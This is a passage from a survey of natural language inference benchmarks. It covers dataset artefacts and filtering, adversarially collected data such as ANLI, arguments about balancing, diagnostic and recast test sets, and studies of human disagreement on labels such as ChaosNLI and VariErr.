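Before filtering, the word "no" was a good sign of contradiction. In the filtered data, examples containing it are never contradictions, and a program that answers "neutral" whenever it finds "no" is right 60% of the time. A model trained on this data would also learn something false about English, since denying a statement is an ordinary way to contradict it.

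Filtering also removes good inferences. "There are animals outdoors" is easy to recognise as an entailment without the premise, but a model still needs to learn that dogs are animals. The problem is how often each clue appears with each label, not any particular pair, so Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the clues across the labels instead, or using software to flag overused patterns while the examples are being written.

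Le Bras and colleagues built a filter, AFLite, that isn't limited to clues already identified. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), they report that filtering SNLI typically lowered accuracy by 15–35%. As with Gururangan and colleagues' easy and hard pairs, part of the drop may be simply because the remaining inferences are harder.

Filtered datasets also haven't stayed difficult for long. SWAG, a 2018 test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene, was hard for most models when it appeared, but *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) reports that BERT soon "solved" it. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) report that accuracy rose from 59% to 86% on SWAG and from 47% to 93% on its successor, HellaSwag. They describe this as an arms race, in which a stronger filter removes the clues that current models can find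 and a larger model then finds subtler ones.

### How ANLI was collected

People can also look for a model's weaknesses directly. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected ANLI by paying workers on Mechanical Turk to fool a model:

1. A worker reads a short passage, which serves as the premise, and receives a target label. The worker writes a hypothesis that fits the label but that the model might get wrong.
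2. The model labels the pair, and the worker sees the probability it gave each label. If the model was right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.
3. If the model was wrong, the worker explains why it might have made the mistake.
4. Two other people check the label, and a third settles disagreements between them. The researchers discard pairs that remain in dispute.
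5. The researchers train a stronger model on the new pairs and the older datasets, and the next round begins.

They did this three times:

| Round | Model to fool | Source of premises | Training pairs | Test pairs | Hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3% |
| 2 | a group of RoBERTa models | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1% |
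| 3 | RoBERTa models trained on more data | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6% |

The development and test sets contain only pairs that fooled the model and passed the check. The training sets also contain pairs the model got right, whose labels nobody checked. Some test pairs come from workers who wrote nothing for the training sets, so a model can't have learned their habits.

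The table below gives RoBERTa's accuracy on the three test sets, with and without the premise. The labels are balanced, so guessing would score 33.3%. FEVER is a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia.

| Training data | Input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | both texts | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | hypothesis only | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |
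| The same, plus FEVER and ANLI | both texts | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| The same, plus FEVER and ANLI | hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

These scores are out of date, but the hypothesis-only results are still useful for judging the method. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI and MultiNLI did no better than chance on ANLI, so the workers had avoided or reversed the clues in those datasets. After training on ANLI as well, the classifier scored 9 to 16 points above chance, so the workers had left new clues. In the last two rounds, giving RoBERTa the premise as well as the hypothesis raised its score by less than three points. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign of how difficult the test sets were, since the same training data produced good results on other datasets.

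The pairs were useful for training. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its accuracy on an existing test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but barely changed its scores on tests of negation and word overlap. It is harder to say whether pairs collected this way make a good test.

### A test made of one model's mistakes

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. One of their reasons is that a new model can do well on such a test by making different mistakes instead of fewer. Here is an invented case. Model A mislabels 1,000 of 10,000 pairs, and those 1,000 become the test:

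| Model | Errors on all 10,000 pairs | Errors on the pairs A got wrong | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 0% |
| B | 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| C | 500 | 500 | 95% | 50% |

Model C makes half as many errors as B but scores 40 points lower on the new test, because all of C's errors are ones that A also made, while 900 of B's errors are on pairs that the test leaves out.

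RoBERTa was a stronger model than BERT. After both had trained on the first round of ANLI, RoBERTa beat BERT on MultiNLI by 90.9% to 86.3%, but on ANLI's second-round test set it scored only 19.3% to BERT's 32.6%. Workers had written that round's examples to fool RoBERTa, so the test set consisted of RoBERTa's mistakes. BERT also scored higher on the third round, by 33.4% to 20.4%.

Bowman and Dahl also object that this method leaves out abilities a model already has, even those essential to the task. According to the expert tags that Williams and colleagues added to ANLI, inferences involving numbers fell from 40.8% of the development pairs in the first round to 20.3% in the third, although numbers were no less important for understanding a text.

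Nie and colleagues could reply that ANLI was meant to change, and that anyone can run another round when models improve. New rounds keep the test difficult but don't make it representative. Bowman and Dahl would accept occasional contests to fool models, as long as researchers also have an ordinary benchmark for measuring progress.

They propose four criteria for such a benchmark:

- A better score should be strong evidence of a better system. The test has to cover the full range of language used in its domain, and artefacts must not be enough to bring a system near human accuracy.
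- The labels should be correct and unambiguous, or the scoring should allow for reasonable disagreement.
- The test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect differences that matter.
- It should not reward systems for harmful social stereotypes. Since people disagree about what counts as harmful, they suggest publishing separate tests for particular biases alongside the main one.

The third criterion costs more to meet as systems improve. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, and a few thousand pairs are usually enough to detect the change. Raising it from 98% to 98.1% also removes one error in twenty, but Bowman and Dahl write that detecting this takes about 100 times as much data. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives a factor of only about 12, which still means tens of thousands of pairs. Bowman and Dahl estimate that labelling 500,000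 pairs ten times each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour.

The first criterion is the most important and the hardest to check. Bowman and Dahl know of no simple test for it, and they see problems with every common way of making a dataset. Ordinary text doesn't come in premises and hypotheses, experts tend to write about phenomena that linguists already study, and untrained workers repeat themselves. In 2021 they thought no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four criteria. Their best suggestions combine methods, such as having experts fill the gaps in a crowdsourced test set or paying workers a bonus for avoiding overused words. These ideas are sensible and would reduce artefacts, but they wouldn't show that none remain.

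### Should any single word predict the label?

To remove artefacts systematically, researchers need to decide which correlations count as artefacts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a strict answer: all correlations between a single word and a label do. They call a task a *competency problem* if each label is equally likely given any one word. With three labels, this means

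p(label | word) = 1/3, for every word and every label

Their reason is that the meaning of a text depends on how its words combine. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews because of reviewers' habits, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in "not amazing" or in a sarcastic remark. The correlation is useful for sorting reviews, but it is a distraction in a test of understanding.

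No real dataset would match the 1/3 exactly, so they use a statistical test to separate real deviations from chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) ÷ √( p₀ × (1 − p₀) ÷ n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 for SNLI. Because they test about 28,000 words at once, they need a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. At their 1% significance level, the threshold is a z of about 5.

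Take an invented word that occurs 30 times, 15 of them in contradictions. Then z = (0.50 − 0.333) ÷ √(0.333 × 0.667 ÷ 30) ≈ 1.9, which is below the threshold. The table compares this word with a more common one that is a weaker clue, in a small dataset and in one ten times as large:

| Word | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | z | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong clue, small dataset | 30 | 50% | 1.9 | no |
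| Strong clue, large dataset | 300 | 50% | 6.1 | yes |
| Weak clue, small dataset | 300 | 38% | 1.7 | no |
| Weak clue, large dataset | 3,000 | 38% | 5.4 | yes |

A larger dataset collected in the same way is just as biased, but the bias is easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of a biased writer. Suppose there are two labels, and an unbiased source would produce sentences containing "amazing" with each label equally often. The writer keeps all the positive ones but rejects negative ones with probability r. The share of positive sentences is then

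0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − r)) = 1 ÷ (2 − r)

If the writer rejects one negative sentence in ten, the share is 52.6%. With the same threshold of about 5, the test would detect this only after the word had occurred almost 9,000 times. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, but not if they share the same ones, for instance because they all read the same instructions.

In SNLI, many more words failed the test than earlier methods had suggested, including common ones such as "for" and "to" (both associated with neutral) and "there" (entailment). A high z means that a correlation is probably real, but the correlation may still be too small to matter. Gardner and colleagues therefore gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI to check whether it had learned these correlations. On average, the model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the input was one of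 the 50 words most associated with that label than when it was one of the 50 least associated. This suggests that the model had learned the correlations, but it had never been trained on single-word inputs and may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

The same test can check whether a remedy works. Gardner and colleagues applied it to the SNLI pairs on which a model's confidence had varied most during training. Far fewer words were linked to a label in these pairs than in a random sample of the same size. This is better evidence that filtering works than a fall in accuracy would be.

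They also analysed a gentler remedy, having people make small edits to existing examples and label the results. Suppose that 90% of the texts containing a word are positive. If every edit reverses the label and leaves the word in place, only 10% of the edited texts containing it will be positive, which is just as biased in the other direction. If half of the edits reverse the label, the positive share will be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. In a set of edited yes-or-no questions, for a typical word, a little under half of the edits changed the answer, and most of the correlations disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews were about as biased as the originals.

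### What complete balancing would remove

Schwartz and Stanovsky reply that balancing single words is not enough, and that balancing everything would be too much. They give a tiny training set of film verdicts as an example:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set passes Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model can still memorise the four phrases without learning what "not" means. It would then label "not very good" as "positive" because it contains "very good".

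Balancing pairs of words as well, by adding "very good" with a negative label, "very bad" with a positive label and so on, would give every phrase both labels and leave nothing to learn. More generally, Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that a dataset contains no usable information if it balances every combination of words up to the length of its longest text. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the artefacts and keep the rest of the information.

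This argument has less force for NLI than for film reviews, because an NLI label belongs to a pair of texts. A dataset could use "The man is sleeping" three times, with premises that entail it, contradict it and leave it open. Neither the hypothesis nor any word in it would then predict the label, but a model could still learn from the pairs. SNLI and MultiNLI already balance their premises this way, because workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. Clues that combine the two texts can't be balanced out without loss. A premise with "dog" and a hypothesis with "animal" often make an entailment, partly because dogs are animals.

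Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that complete balancing would be undesirable even if it were possible. People leave most of what they mean unsaid, so readers rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. These assumptions have exceptions, and a balanced dataset could include as many disappointed recipients as happy ones. A model trained on it would learn that a gift is no evidence of happiness, which is false. This matters for NLI under the RTE definition, where an entailed hypothesis only has to be "most likely true". Under a strictly logical definition, receiving a gift doesn't entail being happy in any case.

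The objection applies mainly to training sets. A balanced test set only checks whether a model can set its assumptions aside when a text contradicts them, without removing what the model learned about gifts and elephants elsewhere. Schwartz and Stanovsky's proposals fit this distinction. They recommend collecting more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, letting models decline to answer when unsure, and replacing large training sets with few-shot testing and larger test sets. They accept that balancing removes some artefacts, and make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want models to unlearn.

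### Dividing the writing between people and a model

Crowd workers write correct examples fairly reliably but tend to repeat themselves. *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) therefore used a language model to write the sentence pairs and people to judge them.

To build the WANLI dataset, Liu et al. (2022) started with the quarter of MultiNLI's pairs on which a RoBERTa model's confidence had varied most during training. For each pair, they found four others that had the same label and that RoBERTa represented similarly. The pairs in a group often shared a pattern of reasoning. In one group, a pair had the premise that each part has a 5 percent probability of being free of defects and the hypothesis that each has a 95 percent chance of a defect. They gave the five pairs to a version of GPT-3 and asked for another like them. For this group, it wrote the premise "1 percent of the seats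 were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied."

A filter then kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions were least stable. Two workers reviewed each pair and could label, revise or discard it. This left 107,885 pairs, of which workers had revised only 3.5%. In early trials, workers who rewrote pairs more freely had often reintroduced the familiar artefacts.

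Liu and colleagues trained copies of RoBERTa on different datasets and compared their accuracy on eight test sets from other sources, including these three:

| Training data | Training pairs | GLUE diagnostic examples | HANS | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 68.5% | 78.1% | 32.4% |
| MultiNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 71.6% | 82.0% | 36.8% |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 72.7% | 89.3% | 41.1% |

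Models trained on WANLI did better than models trained on MultiNLI on all eight test sets, with about a quarter of the data. Adding MultiNLI to WANLI made the results in the table worse, so training on more pairs of the usual kind can hurt performance. It isn't clear which part of the procedure caused the improvement, because testing each part separately would have required paying for several more datasets.

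WANLI still has artefacts. After the researchers balanced its labels, a hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6%, compared with 49.6% on an equally large part of MultiNLI. But a classifier that saw only the premise scored 42.9%, well above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Premises can't reveal the label in MultiNLI, because each one occurs with all three labels. In WANLI, GPT-3 wrote both sentences from a slightly different prompt for each label, so either sentence could contain clues. GPT-3 was also bad at writing contradictions. The filter had kept equal numbers of pairs for each intended label, but workers judged only about 15% of the final pairs to be contradictions.

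WANLI partly shares ANLI's dependence on one model, since both the starting pairs and the pairs kept after filtering were selected using RoBERTa. But WANLI selects pairs that RoBERTa is uncertain about rather than pairs it gets wrong, so RoBERTa won't necessarily fail on them.

### Testing one kind of inference at a time

The remedies so far are all meant to make a single score more meaningful. Another approach is to drop the single score and test each kind of inference separately, as FraCaS did in 1996.

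For GLUE's diagnostic examples, Wang and colleagues took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers, and made small edits involving a chosen feature, such as double negation. The two sentences in a pair share most of their words whatever the label, so counting matching words does little to predict it. Classifiers trained on the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI scored 32.7% and 36.4% on these examples, so they concluded that the set was free of such artefacts. These scores only rule out the clues found in those two datasets, as later results on ANLI demonstrate. The lack of a training set is better protection, because it gives a model little opportunity to learn whatever clues the examples contain.

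Such a set can show that a model handles quantifiers well and double negation badly, but not how well it handles language in general. Experts chose the examples, so the mixture reflects their interests rather than how often each feature occurs. Wang and colleagues describe the set as a tool for analysis, not a benchmark, and advise comparing different models on the same category but not one category with another.

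Experts also disagree about what the categories should be. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) reviewed the main diagnostic sets in English, Arabic and Chinese and found no standard list of phenomena. FraCaS, for example, has a main heading for adjectives, but GLUE puts them under a broader one. Some categories also contain too few problems. FraCaS has only eight about verbs, so one answer changes the score for that category by 12.5 percentage points.

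*Recasting* produces much larger sets. Researchers take a dataset that experts or workers have already annotated for another purpose, and convert it into premises and hypotheses, usually with templates. Poliak, Haldar and colleagues (2018), in *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation*, recast 13 datasets covering seven phenomena and obtained 570,459 pairs, about as many as SNLI has. These pairs illustrate three of the phenomena:

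| Ability | Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an event happened | I'll need to ponder. | The pondering happened. | no |
| Combining a verb with its grammar | Jo didn't remember that she ate. | Jo ate. | yes |
| Combining a verb with its grammar | Jo didn't remember to eat. | Jo ate. | no |
| Recognising a pun | Kim heard that masks have no face value. | Kim heard a pun. | yes |

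The two sentences about Jo are an excellent test because a small change in grammar reverses the conclusion while the hypothesis stays the same. Recasting also removes one source of artefacts, since nobody has to invent hypotheses one by one. But the original annotations can be lopsided, and a recast dataset inherits this. SPR, for example, was recast, and its hypotheses are among the most revealing of the correct label.

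Templates can also produce odd inferences. For example, someone who heard that masks have no face value might have heard it in different words, without the pun. The pair tests whether a system can recognise wordplay, but its label doesn't really follow from its premise. Like Condoravdi and colleagues, Poliak and colleagues treat a low score as more conclusive than a high one.

Chen and Gao (2022), in *Curriculum*, went further and assembled datasets for 36 phenomena, from the meanings of single words to deductive reasoning. They took a RoBERTa model already trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI, and gave it up to 1,000 more examples per label of each phenomenon. They then compared it with a hypothesis-only model:

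| Result | Phenomena |
|---|---|
| The full model did well and the hypothesis-only model did badly | 11 |
| Both did well | 12 |
| The full model was not much better than the hypothesis-only model | 13 |

Only the first row is good evidence that RoBERTa had learned the inference being tested. For the 12 phenomena in the second row, it may have used clues in the hypotheses. A dataset named after one phenomenon can therefore have the same problem as SNLI, and its name makes a high score easier to misread. Some of the names are also broad. For example, one of the 36 "phenomena" is HellaSwag, a whole dataset that its makers had filtered to be hard for earlier models.

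Chen and Gao also divided each dataset into simple and hard pairs, and tested whether training on one group improved performance on the other. It did so in both directions for only eight phenomena. On relations between entities, a model trained on simple pairs scored 83% on other simple pairs but 38% on hard ones. They conclude that the model had fitted its training data without learning the general skill. That is probably part of the explanation, but they had defined "hard" by how little the text helped a model predict the correct label. Some of the gap therefore came from how they split the data, just as RoBERTa's low scores on ANLI came from how that dataset was built.

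## What does a score mean when people disagree on the label?

Even a benchmark without shortcuts usually gives no credit for an answer that only a minority of annotators chose. Whether this is fair depends on why the minority disagreed. They may have made a mistake or read the sentences in a different but reasonable way. Researchers call the second kind of disagreement *human label variation*. Five labels per pair are too few to tell the two apart, so several teams have collected many more.

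### One opinion or two?

*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) took 100 short pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and the second RTE challenge, and asked 50 people on Mechanical Turk about each pair. Each person rated the hypothesis on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true" instead of choosing a label. The middle of the slider was for hypotheses that the premise leaves open. Removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable answers left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 judgements each.

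If the disagreement were only noise, the judgements should cluster around a single value. They tested this in four steps:

1. Set aside ten of a pair's judgements.
2. Fit a single bell curve to the rest.
3. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the same judgements, and let the program choose how many curves it needs.
4. Compare how well the two models predict the ten judgements from step 1.

The last step guards against finding groups that aren't there. Adding a curve can always make the model fit the judgements used to fit it more closely, but if the extra curve only captures random variation, the model will predict new judgements badly.

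One curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of pairs, the mixture gave a second curve more than a fifth of the weight, and the mixtures rarely predicted the new judgements worse than the single curve did. One of the divided pairs depends on whether "swatting" something means hitting it with force, and another on whether what a person confesses must be true.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski spread their sample across datasets and labels, so the 20% is not an estimate for any particular benchmark. It may also be slightly too high. Two curves fit a lopsided set of answers better than one does, so some of these pairs may have just one group of answers, piled up at one end of the slider. But the published examples have two clear peaks, and averaging their answers would give a value that few people chose.

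### ChaosNLI: a hundred labels per pair

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) then collected labels on a much larger scale. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* describes their dataset, ChaosNLI, which has 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MultiNLI pairs. A third part covers a related task, αNLI, in which people choose the more plausible of two explanations for a sequence of events. Workers first had to pass a test of five easy pairs, which about 40% failed, and a tenth of their later work consisted of hidden checks.

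The hundred workers sometimes disagreed sharply with the original five:

| Premise (shortened) | Hypothesis (shortened) | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person glides with a huge parachute at sunrise. | The person is falling to safety. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones. | A woman is listening to music. | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
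| He saw Adrin's hands cocking two pistols. | He saw Adrin preparing to fire. | 2 entailment, 3 neutral | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |

Collecting more labels settled the label for the second and third pairs, but not for the first. It also changed the majority label for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs.

Nie and colleagues deliberately chose pairs on which only three of the original five labels agreed, so these rates don't represent SNLI and MultiNLI as a whole. The changed labels make up 3.8% of SNLI's full development set and 5.1% of MultiNLI's. If all the other labels are right, a system that always gave the hundred workers' majority answer would score about 96% on SNLI and 95% on MultiNLI. RoBERTa scored about 91% on both, so doubtful gold labels may account for a good part of its errors.

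Nie and colleagues also tested nine models dating from 2018 to 2020 on the SNLI and MultiNLI pairs, grouped by how much the hundred workers agreed. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. The researchers question whether it is worth trying to raise scores on the low-agreement pairs, since the "correct" answer is little more than a guess at which label has a few more votes.

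Some majority labels change when different people do the labelling. A second group of 100 people labelled 200 pairs from each dataset, and their majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI pairs but only 86% of the MultiNLI pairs.

### Measuring the distance between a model and people

Accuracy uses only the most popular label. To compare a model with the full spread of opinion, researchers treat the hundred labels as probabilities. One MultiNLI pair in ChaosNLI divided people three ways:

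- **Premise:** Tourist Information offices can be very helpful.
- **Hypothesis:** Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful.
- **Labels:** 25 entailment, 49 neutral, 26 contradiction.

All three answers are understandable. "Can be" suggests that the offices are not always helpful, so some people will choose entailment. Strictly speaking, the premise doesn't establish whether the hypothesis is true or false, which supports neutral. Someone who reads the premise as general praise for the offices may choose contradiction.

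*Entropy* measures how divided the labels are:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of people who chose a label, and the sum covers the three labels. The result is 0 if everyone agrees and log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, if the labels are equally common. For this pair it is

0.25 × 2.00 + 0.49 × 1.03 + 0.26 × 1.94 ≈ 1.51 bits,

which is close to the maximum.

Entropy describes only the people. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares them with a model. Suppose that a hypothetical model gives neutral a probability of 90% and each of the other labels 5%. The calculation has three steps:

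1. Average the two distributions, label by label. This gives m = 15% entailment, 69.5% neutral and 15.5% contradiction.
2. Measure how far each distribution is from that average, using Σ p × log₂(p ÷ m). The result is 0.131 for the people and 0.175 for the model.
3. Take the mean of the two results, which is 0.153.

The table compares this model with two other ways of answering:

| Answer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Divergence from the 100 people | Square root |
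|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.153 | 0.391 |
| One person who is certain of "neutral" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.319 | 0.565 |
| Equal probabilities | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.018 | 0.136 |

The last column gives the square root because some studies report that instead, usually under the name Jensen–Shannon *distance*. Both versions are abbreviated JSD. The values also depend on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the hypothetical model's divergence would be 0.106 and its square root 0.326. The same comparison can therefore appear in print as 0.11, 0.15, 0.33 or 0.39, so figures from different papers can't be compared without checking the formula.

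The table also shows a weakness of the measure. Equal probabilities come closest to people's labels, although a program could give them without reading either sentence. On pairs that divide people, a program can therefore score well by hedging, whether or not it understands the sentences.

In ChaosNLI, none of the nine models predicted the spread of human labels on the MultiNLI pairs better than giving every label equal probability. Nie and colleagues report the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where lower is better. Equal probabilities scored 0.302 and the best model scored 0.306. On the SNLI pairs, where people agreed more, the best model scored 0.220 and equal probabilities 0.383. A second group of people scored 0.070 on MultiNLI and 0.061 on SNLI, so human opinion was far more predictable than the models' answers suggested. *Lost in Inference* later compared newer models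 with people in a similar way.

### Mistakes and reasonable differences

A hundred labels per pair show how people disagree, but some of those labels are mistakes. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate mistakes from real disagreement by asking annotators for reasons. Four annotators with training in computational linguistics labelled 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, choosing one or more labels for each pair and writing a sentence to explain each choice. At least a month later, they read all the explanations, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

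Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if everyone who gave it later rejected their own explanation. In one clear error, the premise was about people who made little effort to convert local inhabitants to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. An annotator chose entailment and explained that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand", which has nothing to do with the pair. All four annotators, including the one who wrote it, rejected this explanation.

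Other cases are harder to judge. In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. An annotator chose contradiction but later changed their mind, so the label counts as an error. Two of the other three annotators thought the first annotator's explanation made sense, so the label would have passed a majority vote among them.

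The choice of judge makes a large difference to the totals:

| Labels kept | Different labels across the 500 pairs | Average per pair | Agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those that an author still accepted | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that most of the other annotators accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The researchers' definition classed 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) as errors. Letting the other annotators decide would have raised the share to about 27%. Some of the rise in agreement is automatic, because removing unpopular labels leaves fewer to disagree about. But many pairs still had more than one label after the annotators had reconsidered their own, so carelessness can't explain all the disagreement.

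Rare labels aren't necessarily wrong, either. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how many of ChaosNLI's hundred workers had chosen them, and only 35 of the 100 rarest were errors. Deleting minority answers would therefore remove many that the annotators who gave them could defend.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the second round of VariErr. They wanted to know whether the annotators were aiming at one shared answer and sometimes missing it, or whether each had a stable way of reading the pairs. They estimated how much of the variation in acceptance came from each source:

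| Source of variation | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| Who judged the explanation | 1.16 |
| Which pair it was about | 0.94 |
| The particular combination of writer and judge | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the explanation | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that stable individual readings describe the data better than a single shared truth, but the figures support this only weakly. The judge accounts for the most variation, but this may only mean that some people are stricter than others about every explanation. Better evidence of different readings would be certain annotators consistently accepting one another's reasoning, and that effect is only a quarter as large as the effect of the pair itself. The study also had only four annotators. A mixture of individual readings and a shared truth fits the results at least as well.

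### Where does the disagreement come from?

People may disagree on a label because they read the sentences without context and imagine different situations. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with sentences from Wikipedia in which they had replaced one word. Some people saw only the original word and its replacement, some saw the full sentences, and some also saw the paragraph around the premise.

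More context led to more disagreement. The variance of the judgements was 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, most people agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking", but when they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, many decided that it ruled picnicking out. Fatigue could explain part of the increase, since paragraphs take more effort. But fatigue should scatter the answers rather than split them into groups, and the evidence of separate groups was stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for single words.

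Showing people the original photo didn't clearly reduce disagreement either. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026) took 225 SNLI pairs with the gold label neutral and had five people judge each one twice, first with the caption as the premise and then with the photo. The photo changed the majority label on about half of the pairs. But disagreement rose on 85 pairs and fell on 63, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero.

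The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. With captions, the average was 5.39 on unanimous pairs and 4.67 on pairs that split three to two, so many of the people who disagreed were fairly sure of their answers. Photos can be unclear too, for example when an object is blurred, so this experiment doesn't show that the details missing from captions are harmless.

Annotators' explanations help show why they disagree. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the explanations in VariErr and the smaller LiveNLI dataset (122 MultiNLI pairs) into eight kinds of reasoning. These include word meaning, factual knowledge and "absence of mention", where the annotator notes that the premise doesn't mention something in the hypothesis.

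Annotators sometimes gave the same kind of reason for different labels. Two annotators might both notice that the premise doesn't mention something, but one chooses neutral and the other contradiction. They seem to agree about the text but disagree about how to use the labels. Some annotators also chose the same label for different reasons.

Hong and colleagues also found that annotators had strong personal habits. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferences from world knowledge in 54% of explanations, and another in 16%. In VariErr, the share of neutral labels ranged from 44% for one annotator to nearly 60% for another, although all four labelled the same pairs. A gold label chosen by a few people can therefore depend on who labelled the pair.

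Logic turns out to be a minor source. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested whether people disagree more about sentences that contain negation, quantifiers or other words that affect *monotonicity*. This is the direction in which one can safely replace a word with a more general or more specific one:

| Sentence | Replace "dogs" with "animals" | Replace "dogs" with "puppies" |
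|---|---|---|
| Some dogs bark. | follows | doesn't follow |
| No dogs bark. | doesn't follow | follows |
| Most dogs bark. | doesn't follow | doesn't follow |

People are usually right to generalise from "some dogs" to "some animals", but they make a mistake when they generalise the same way from "no dogs" to "no animals". They might therefore disagree more about the labels for sentences with words like "no".

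A program sorted the hypotheses of the 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI by their monotonicity. These categories explained 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in label entropy. Adding counts of negations and several types of quantifier, in both premises and hypotheses, raised this only to 5.0%. Hypotheses with words like "no" or "most" drew slightly more disagreement on average, but Choi calculated that the program's sorting errors could account for most of the difference. On the pairs that are also in VariErr, people made errors and gave each kind of reason at similar rates whether or not the hypothesis contained such words.

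In Choi's models, the source of the pair mattered more than the monotonicity of the hypothesis. Entropy differed by about 0.25 bits between SNLI and MultiNLI, compared with about 0.03 bits for monotonicity. This may be partly because MultiNLI has no photographs to suggest a shared scene, but it also covers many more kinds of text.

The original annotators had disagreed on all these pairs, so Choi's percentages might differ in a sample that included easy pairs. The program also identified monotonicity mainly from a list of words and could miss effects that depend on the structure of the whole sentence.

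### Does written reasoning bring models closer to people?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This could help them notice other readings of a sentence, or it could make them overconfident in one. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven such models on the three parts of ChaosNLI. All seven have downloadable weights and are much smaller than the strongest current systems. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each answer before and after it wrote its reasoning.

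Reasoning reduced the divergence from people in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were ByteDance's Seed model on the SNLI and MultiNLI pairs. With reasoning, accuracy rose for all seven models on SNLI but fell for five of them on MultiNLI.

To find out whether the reasoning or the model was responsible, Chen and colleagues gave every model the reasoning written by each of the others. They then calculated how much of the difference between results came from each source:

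| Result | Dataset | Due to the reasoning text | Due to the model reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | MultiNLI | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy | SNLI | 98.6% | 0.2% |
| Divergence from people | MultiNLI | 8.7% | 83.3% |
| Divergence from people | SNLI | 22.2% | 67.7% |
| Match with people's ranking of the labels | MultiNLI | 13.1% | 71.1% |
| Match with people's ranking of the labels | SNLI | 3.3% | 81.7% |

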